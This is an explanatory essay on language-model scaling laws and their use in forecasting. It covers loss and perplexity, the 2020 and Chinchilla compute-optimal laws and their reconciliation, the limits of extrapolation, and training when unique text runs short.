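# Scaling laws and theories of self-supervised learning as tools for forecasting AI capabilities

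## How language models are pretrained and what their loss measures

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine learning model's performance to how much went into making it. For language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, the inputs are model size, training text and computation. Performance is usually measured by loss, the model's error in predicting text. As Weng notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), loss falls predictably as the inputs grow, and plotting it against an input on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. AI companies use this regularity to plan training runs. Forecasters combine it with theories of why this kind of training works, and with estimates of what research effort yields, to predict what future models will be able to do and when.

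### From raw text to a base model

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, each usually a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. The language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of these tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Large models have many billions of parameters.

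Pretraining sets the model's parameters, which start out random. The steps here follow the order in Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026). The model goes through a sequence of real text and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The training program computes a loss from those probabilities, which is high when the actual tokens got little probability. It then uses gradient descent to change the parameters so that this text becomes more likely. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for all the parameters at once, whether increasing or decreasing each one would lower the loss and how steeply, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this with new batches of text, through trillions of tokens.

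Next-token prediction needs no hand labeling, because the document already contains each next token. Training in which the data supply their own answers is called self-supervised, and it takes other forms too. In masked training, the program hides some tokens in the middle of a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. In contrastive training, the model learns to give similar internal representations to things that belong together, such as two crops of the same photograph, and different ones to things that don't. The big chat and coding models are pretrained with next-token prediction, and most of the scaling laws that matter for forecasting are about it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the field's many other methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large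 body of text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text; given a question, it may continue with more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Experts describe the roles of the two stages differently. The textbook author Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. The difference matters for forecasting because loss measures only the base model, so the more post-training adds,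 the less forecasters can infer from loss about the finished model.

### Loss and perplexity

For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a text begins "She poured the" and goes on "tea into a cup", and suppose the model gave these probabilities to the four tokens as it came to them:

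| Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| into | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| cup | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The negative logs add up to about 4.61, so their average, the loss, is about 1.15 nats per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{1.15} \approx 3.16$, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Perplexity can also be calculated directly from the probabilities. The four probabilities multiply to 1/100, the probability the model gave to the whole phrase, and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.16.

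The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual token. It doesn't matter whether the model gave "coffee" a higher probability than "tea", or how it divided the rest of the probability among other tokens. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A token that the model gave a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9 nats, more than the total for the phrase above. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 nats per token.

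Small differences in loss between good models compound over many tokens. A drop of 0.1 nats per token makes each actual token about 10% more probable on (geometric) average, which multiplies the probability of a thousand-token document by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

A model can reach a low loss on text it has already seen by memorising it. Developers therefore measure loss on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data, and the choice of that text affects the result. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that evaluations commonly report perplexity on one undivided body of held-out data, as if it represented all other text, and built a benchmark that covers 546 separate domains of English and code. The practice continues. When OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models in November 2026, it used held-out text from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting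 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Those figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's code, not how well they predict other text such as novels or medical records.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because different tokenizers, data sets and training methods all shift the score. The blogger thezvi raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In the tea example, suppose another tokenizer treats "into a" as a single token, and the model still gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/100. The average is now over three tokens instead of four, so the loss rises to 1.54 and the perplexity to 4.64, although the model predicts the phrase exactly as well as before. Dividing the total by characters or bytes, rather than by tokens, removes this distortion.

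Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because it could not be certain of the next word. After "She poured the", the next word could be "tea", "milk" or "concrete". The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, $E$. The rest is the model's reducible loss, and more training can lower only this part. Researchers cannot observe $E$ directly for human text, so they estimate it from the shape of the curve as loss falls. Any error in the curve carries over into the estimate.

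### Compute, and what a power law is

Three letters describe the size of a training run: $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of training tokens and $C$ for compute, the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb connects them. Running the model forward on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so $2N$ operations. Backpropagation costs about twice that, another $4N$. Over the whole run,

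$$C \approx 6ND$$

The rule leaves out some computation, notably a part that grows with the length of the passage, but it is close enough for most purposes. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about $10^{26}$ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than this to train, and many took far less.

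A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by some other fixed factor. For loss it takes the form

$$L(X) = E + A X^{-k}$$

where $X$ is the input (parameters, tokens or compute), $A$ is a constant and the exponent $k$ sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. Take some invented numbers. Let $E$ be 1.50 nats, let the reducible loss start at 1.00, and let every tenfold rise in the input remove a fifth of the reducible loss that remains:

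| Input (relative) | Reducible loss | Base-10 log of reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.800 | −0.097 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.640 | −0.194 | 2.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | −0.291 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | −0.388 | 1.91 |

The third column falls by 0.097 at every step, which is why a power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Taking logs of $y = AX^{-k}$ gives $\log y = \log A - k \log X$, the equation of a line with slope $-k$. The gains in the last column shrink from 0.20 nats for the first tenfold increase in input to 0.10 for the fourth. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 1,300 times the input.

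Only the reducible loss gives a straight line. The total loss bends as it nears $E$, so a line fitted to it has the wrong slope. Across the table above, the total loss falls as if the exponent were about 0.03, less than a third of its real value. Other fitting choices also affect the forecast. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed the scaling-law literature in *(Mis)Fitting* and traced disagreements between studies to such choices, including the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method.

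### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers were extrapolating such curves before large language models existed. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to know whether a network for recognising handwritten digits was worth training on a full database when they had only seen it trained on part of one. They modelled the error on test examples as $a + b/l^k$ and the error on training examples as $a - b/l^k$, where $l$ is the number of training examples and $a$ is the value that both approach as $l$ grows. Adding the two errors gives $2a$, and subtracting the training error from the test error gives $2b/l^k$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few runs on small training sets are then enough to estimate $a$, $b$ and $k$.

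Cortes and colleagues used results from three smaller training sets to predict that a modified version of LeNet, an early digit-reading network, would make less than half as many errors as the original when trained on the full 60,000 digits. The prediction made three weeks of training seem worthwhile, and the measured error was close to it. They also warned against training every candidate on one small data set and keeping the best, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database larger than 15,000.

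Twenty-four years later a team at Baidu Research did this on a much larger scale, using roughly 50 years' worth of processor time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, cut each training set into pieces that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model at each size, and scored them all on the same held-out data. Error followed a power law in all four of the fields they tried, with very different slopes:

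| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | −0.066 | 86% |
| German–English translation | share of tokens wrong | −0.128 (projected) | 74% |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | cross-entropy | −0.35 | 45% |

The rows use different measures, so they are only loosely comparable, but language stands out for how slowly its loss falls as data grows. At the fitted rate, halving the loss of a word-level model would take about 39,000 times as much data. Some of this slowness may come from the irreducible loss, which these fits did not separate out. Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and none of the fitted curves in the table is that steep.

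Hestness and colleagues found that better designs did not make the scaling curve steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent on word prediction, and changing the optimiser on character prediction lowered the whole curve by about 5% without changing its slope. The largest runs tended to drift above the line, but more careful tuning brought them most of the way back, so a bend in a scaling curve can mean a badly tuned run rather than a real limit. They expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, but their experiments on real tasks did not reach that point.

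The field was slow to act on this. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that before the 2020s most AI researchers looked to new architectures for progress. It also reports that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later headed rival AI companies, say the discovery of scaling laws led them to build ever larger systems.

### From spending to dates

A forecast of capabilities starts with money and research. Money buys compute and data, while research raises compute efficiency, so that a given performance takes less compute. Forecasters multiply compute by compute efficiency to get effective compute. If a developer doubles its compute in a year and also halves the compute that a given loss requires, its effective compute grows fourfold. Forecasters then use a scaling law to predict the loss from effective compute and data.

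Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 nats whether a model can repair a program or pass a chemistry exam. These are downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than predicting the training text. A benchmark is a fixed set of downstream tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers test different models on the same questions. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasts have to account for post-training separately, and its effect can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning.

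Some forecasters estimate when an ability will appear from the growth rate of effective compute. If the ability should appear after four more tenfold increases, that takes 6.6 years at fourfold growth a year and 8.4 years at threefold growth, so a modest disagreement about the rate moves the date by almost two years. Other forecasters extend a trend in the abilities themselves, for instance in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. These scores are uncertain (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4), and the slope of the trend has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places an acceleration at roughly the time when reasoning models arrived and the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. Extending a straight line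 through the earlier models would therefore have given dates that were too late for the later scores.

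## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

### The laws of 2020

Three years after the Baidu study, a team mostly at OpenAI measured how loss depends on parameters, data and compute together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. (The first author is the Kaplan who is now at Anthropic.) The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one input was scarce, loss followed a power law in that input:

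| Scarce input | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 84% |
| Tokens | −0.095 | 80% |
| Compute, spent optimally | −0.050 | 89% |

The percentages apply to the total loss, because these laws contain no irreducible term. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the lines had to flatten eventually, but they saw no bend in their data. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, stayed higher than loss on the training data by a roughly constant amount as both fell.

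The practical advice was to spend most new compute on larger models and to stop training early, with the loss still about 10% above its eventual value. The best $N$ grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the best $D$ only as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times more compute called for about five times the parameters and twice the tokens. The industry followed this advice with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

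Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their own laws must fail. If data grows as slowly with compute as they recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a loss below the minimum the data law gives for that many tokens. The two laws cross at about $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7 nats. Gopher, trained with $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, came close to that point.

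### Chinchilla: three ways to find the best split

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

In the first, they trained each size of model for four lengths of time and plotted loss against compute for every run. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they noted the model size that gave the lowest loss. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$.

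The second method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. With compute fixed, larger models train on fewer tokens. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest get too little training. The model size with the lowest loss grew as compute to the power of 0.49.

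The third method fits one equation to all the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink. This method gave an exponent of 0.46 for the growth of the optimal parameter count with compute. All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which contradicts the advice from 2020.

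The methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, so Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a slightly different data mix and a better optimiser (the program that updates the parameters), so the split between parameters and data may not explain all of the improvement. These were also the only two comparable runs at that scale.

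### Deriving the optimum

With $C = 6ND$ and $C$ fixed, choosing $N$ also settles $D = C/6N$. Loss then depends on $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger $N$ shrinks the second term and raises the third. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which, after multiplying through by $N$, gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

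In words, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally. Solving for the two quantities:

$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $N^{*}$ and $D^{*}$ both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Substituting $N^{*}$ and $D^{*}$ into the loss formula gives a reducible loss that falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

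The equation needs accurate constants to be useful, and the published ones were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and refitted the equation.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
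| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. Its error bars were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20 per parameter. The refit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods.

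For Gopher's budget, $C/6$ is $9.6 \times 10^{22}$, $G$ comes to 0.12, and the exponents for $N$ and $D$ are 0.513 and 0.487. The first row below follows from these, and each further row has ten times the compute:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
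| $5.76 \times 10^{24}$ | 235 billion | 4.08 trillion | 17 | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| $5.76 \times 10^{25}$ | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 16 | 0.069 | 1.886 |

The first row nearly matches Chinchilla. Ten times the compute multiplies parameters by 3.3 and tokens by 3.1, removes a third of the reducible loss, and lowers the total by 0.053 nats. The formula also shows that Gopher had too little data for its size. Its limited size added 0.050 nats to the loss and its limited data added 0.132. With the irreducible loss, the total is 2.000. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075, and the total is 1.974.

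### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the step that the optimiser takes at each update. Developers usually shrink it over the course of a run, and the 2020 study had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting one thing at a time. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two sets of web text, and recorded the exponent $a$ in $N^{*} \propto C^{a}$ at each stage:

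| Setup | $a$, OpenWebText2 | $a$, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

(The 2020 study's raw exponent was 0.88. The famous 0.73 came after an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens per update.)

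The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small share of the compute in a large model, but leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by up to about 90%. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The 2020 experiments used 1.6 billion tokens of warmup for every model, which was at least as long as the ideal training run for many of the small ones. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to finish warmup. Past that point, the best number of tokens rose only slowly with compute, so it appeared that nearly all additional compute should go into larger models. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected of skewing the results,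 made little difference.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used algebra to explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. The 2020 study had left embedding parameters out of $N$. These make up the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, and they are half of all parameters in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was exactly true, generated artificial training curves for models of the 2020 sizes, and counted parameters the 2020 way. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. So even if the Chinchilla law held exactly, the 2020 method would still have recommended giant models. As a check, they trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings.

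The same counting rule and the missing $E$ also explain most of the gap between the two studies' curves for loss against compute. The 2020 exponent was 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 to 0.178 for the reducible loss. Applying the 2020 study's method to data generated from the Chinchilla formula gives exponents of 0.066 to 0.069.

These distortions all shrink as models grow. They caused problems because developers fitted a line to results from small models, where the distortions were large, and extended it to models hundreds of times bigger. Readers of a scaling study often can't check for such distortions. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 don't specify how parameters or compute were counted, 23 don't describe how the curve was fitted, and only 19 came with analysis code. Only 13 included a trained model above 2 billion parameters.

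### Keeping every model on the curve

A scaling curve shows what well-trained models achieve, so producing each point on it takes engineering. Signals passing through a deeper or wider network can grow or shrink until training diverges or stalls. Developers have to choose the learning rate, batch size and initial parameter values to suit each scale. They also have to keep the data mix the same, because points from different mixes belong to different curves.

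Porian and colleagues measured how warmup length, optimiser tuning and learning-rate decay affect loss at different scales. At the smallest scales, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to half a nat. At their largest scales neither helped much, while learning-rate decay became increasingly useful. Poor tuning of the small models therefore raises their loss, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and forecasts from it too optimistic. Only their fully tuned series of models followed a power law with an irreducible term that extrapolated well. They suggest treating a predictable trend as a sign that the tuning is right.

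### How far the curve can be trusted

Tokens per parameter grow as $C^{1-2a}$, so any error in $a$ is doubled in the exponent. If $a$ is off by 0.02, about one standard error in the refit, the recommended ratio is off by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5 after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Allowing for all the uncertainty in their constants, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio for runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

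That range matters less than it seems to, because loss is nearly constant close to the best ratio. By the refitted formula, the best ratio at $10^{26}$ operations is 16 tokens per parameter. Training at 4 instead raises the loss by 0.002 nats, which about 19% more compute would offset. Developers take advantage of this flexibility. Porian and colleagues note that they increasingly train mid-sized models on well over the compute-optimal number of tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

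The height of the curve is a bigger problem for forecasters. At ten thousand times Gopher's compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.75 nats and the refitted ones 1.85, although both sets come from the same experiments. At about $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the published curve drops below the refit's irreducible loss, which no amount of compute could reach under the refit. Individual runs also affect the fit a lot. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five outliers that had very few tokens for their model size. Including them raises $E$ from 1.82 to 1.89, a bigger change than a tenfold increase in compute brings in the table above.

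These calculations all assume that the equation has the right form. In it the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does: raising $N$ and $D$ together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains add up to. Their equation puts an extra exponent $q$ around the two terms,

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{q} + E$$

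and reduces to the Chinchilla formula when $q = 1$. They fitted both equations to runs of up to about $10^{21}$ operations and then predicted three runs of around $10^{22}$. The Chinchilla formula missed by 5.2% on average and theirs by 0.7%. For a loss near 2 nats, 5% is 0.1 nats, about twice what ten times the compute buys. On a second collection of runs the improvement at the far end was slight, from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the new form is not a clear winner everywhere. But the best tokens-per-parameter ratios under the two equations drift a hundredfold apart at the compute of frontier models, far outside the range of 4 to 40, which takes the Chinchilla form for granted.

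Scaling laws have also accurately predicted the loss of runs larger than those used to fit them. Porian and colleagues used their tuned laws to choose the size and settings for one run at $8 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about three times the compute of their largest other run, and its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend. OpenAI extrapolated much further with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its internal code with high accuracy by fitting a power law with an irreducible term to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. The report doesn't disclose the model's size or compute, so outsiders can't redo the fit.

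A company that trains its small and large models with the same recipe and data can make such predictions most reliably. An outside forecaster usually has to use constants fitted to somebody else's models. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover.

### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought essay on the "scaling paradox", accepts that the curves are smooth and long-lasting but argues that they are bad news. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 nats to 3 takes about a million times the compute. The corresponding powers for data and parameters are 11 and 13. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely have powers above 3. Better algorithms reduce the compute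 needed by some factor, but in Ord's view they don't change the power. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because their curve flattens even on logarithmic axes.

These numbers depend heavily on how performance is measured. One divided by the total loss understates improvement, because the total includes the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the reducible loss, the part above that floor, would be more meaningful once the curve begins to level off. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it means compute grows as a power of the improvement between 5 and 6, instead of 20. However, this measure relies on $E$, the estimate of the irreducible loss, which changed a lot between fits.

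A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in capability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy to predict or unpredictable for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a model that learns to do it raises its probability for the right answer from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.004 nats. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which technologies produced it. The refitted formula puts Gopher and Chinchilla 0.026 nats apart, and their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 percentage points. But one pair of models can't establish how benchmark scores change with loss in general, and a small drop in loss could just as well come from better guesses at people's names.

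Ord concedes that real-world effects may scale far better than loss does, and that the companies had room to increase their spending thousands of times over in pursuit of a very large prize. Ord also observes that if revenue grows more than proportionally with spending, one would expect a small number of companies, each investing as much as it can. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the practical burden depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent, and that progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns.

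## What happens when fresh text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model sees every training token once, so $D$ measures both how much the model trains and how much distinct text it sees. A second pass over the same corpus adds training but no new text, and it gives the model a chance to memorise the corpus. If memorisation goes far enough, held-out loss rises while training loss keeps falling, which is called overfitting. The formula can't represent this because its predicted loss always falls as $D$ grows.

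Finding enough fresh text for compute-optimal scaling is getting harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows 3%. Under compute-optimal scaling, four times the compute requires about twice as many tokens.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced $D$ with an effective number of tokens, the amount of fresh text that would do the same good. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and varied how often the text repeated. Up to four passes (or epochs) made almost no difference. A model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. For $U$ unique tokens and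 $m$ passes, their formula is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + \tau\left(1 - e^{-(m-1)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

The constant $\tau$, which they fitted at about 15.4, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before, and no number of passes can make a corpus worth more than 16.4 times its size. Suppose a developer trains a model of 5 billion parameters on a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The last two columns use the refitted Chinchilla constants:

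| Passes | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass | Loss from limited data (nats) | Same, if every token were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100% | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 373 billion | 85% | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 40 | 1,518 billion | 8% | 0.073 | 0.051 |

Four passes are nearly as good as four times the text. Forty are worth about fifteen times the text, for forty times the compute.

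### When more passes do harm

The last row is too optimistic. In this formula another pass always helps a little, however many came before. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

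$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(mU)^{\beta}} + P\,(m-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, and the fourth is the cost of overfitting, with $P$ a fitted constant. The cost is higher for a large model on a small corpus. To test a more flexible version with four fitted constants, Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million unique tokens and trained the model that each formula implied was best:

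| Formula followed | Perplexity, $10^{19}$ operations | Perplexity, $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations | Model at the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 18.95 | 20.44 | 700 million parameters, 10 passes |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 18.65 | 19.34 | 950 million parameters, 7 passes |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 18.48 | 17.73 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 passes |

Under the two older formulas, doubling the compute made the model worse.

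Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, directly measured how much repetition raises the loss by comparing each run on repeated text with a run of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss was about $0.0203\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte, where $z = (m-1)N/U$. This is nearly the same penalty as in the simple formula. At four bytes per token, it adds 0.007 nats to the four-pass run in the example above and 0.115 nats to the forty-pass run. Adding these to the last column of the table gives 0.126 for four passes and 0.166 for forty, so the longer run is worse, and the best number of passes is around ten. This extrapolates well beyond their runs, which stopped at 16 passes and 361 million parameters, but it shows how much the choice of formula matters.

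So four passes is not a general limit. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes in runs with 300. With the corpus fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but it hardly changed when the corpus grew with the model. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, a theoretical study of linear regression, Yan et al. (2026) also found that the safe number of passes depends on the size and distribution of the data.

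The order of repetition matters too. Chai and Xiong raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte (about 1.3 nats per token) just by replaying each piece of the corpus several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats out. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that when only part of the corpus repeats, an intermediate number of repeats does the most damage.

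### Using compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed corpus if compute were unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, repeating the text and enlarging the model both eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was about 3.75 nats.

Their first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step to discourage memorisation. The usual setting is 0.1, and their largest models needed more than 30 times that. Loss then fell steadily as the model grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

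The other remedy was ensembling, which averages the scores that several separately trained models give each token. One theory is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, while separate models pick up different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. Increasing both model size and ensemble size lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

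The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That estimate relies on extrapolating one fitted curve from another, to an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text, but took thousands of times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass over the same corpus. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, so they trained a single model of 300 million parameters on the original text and text generated by eight models of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

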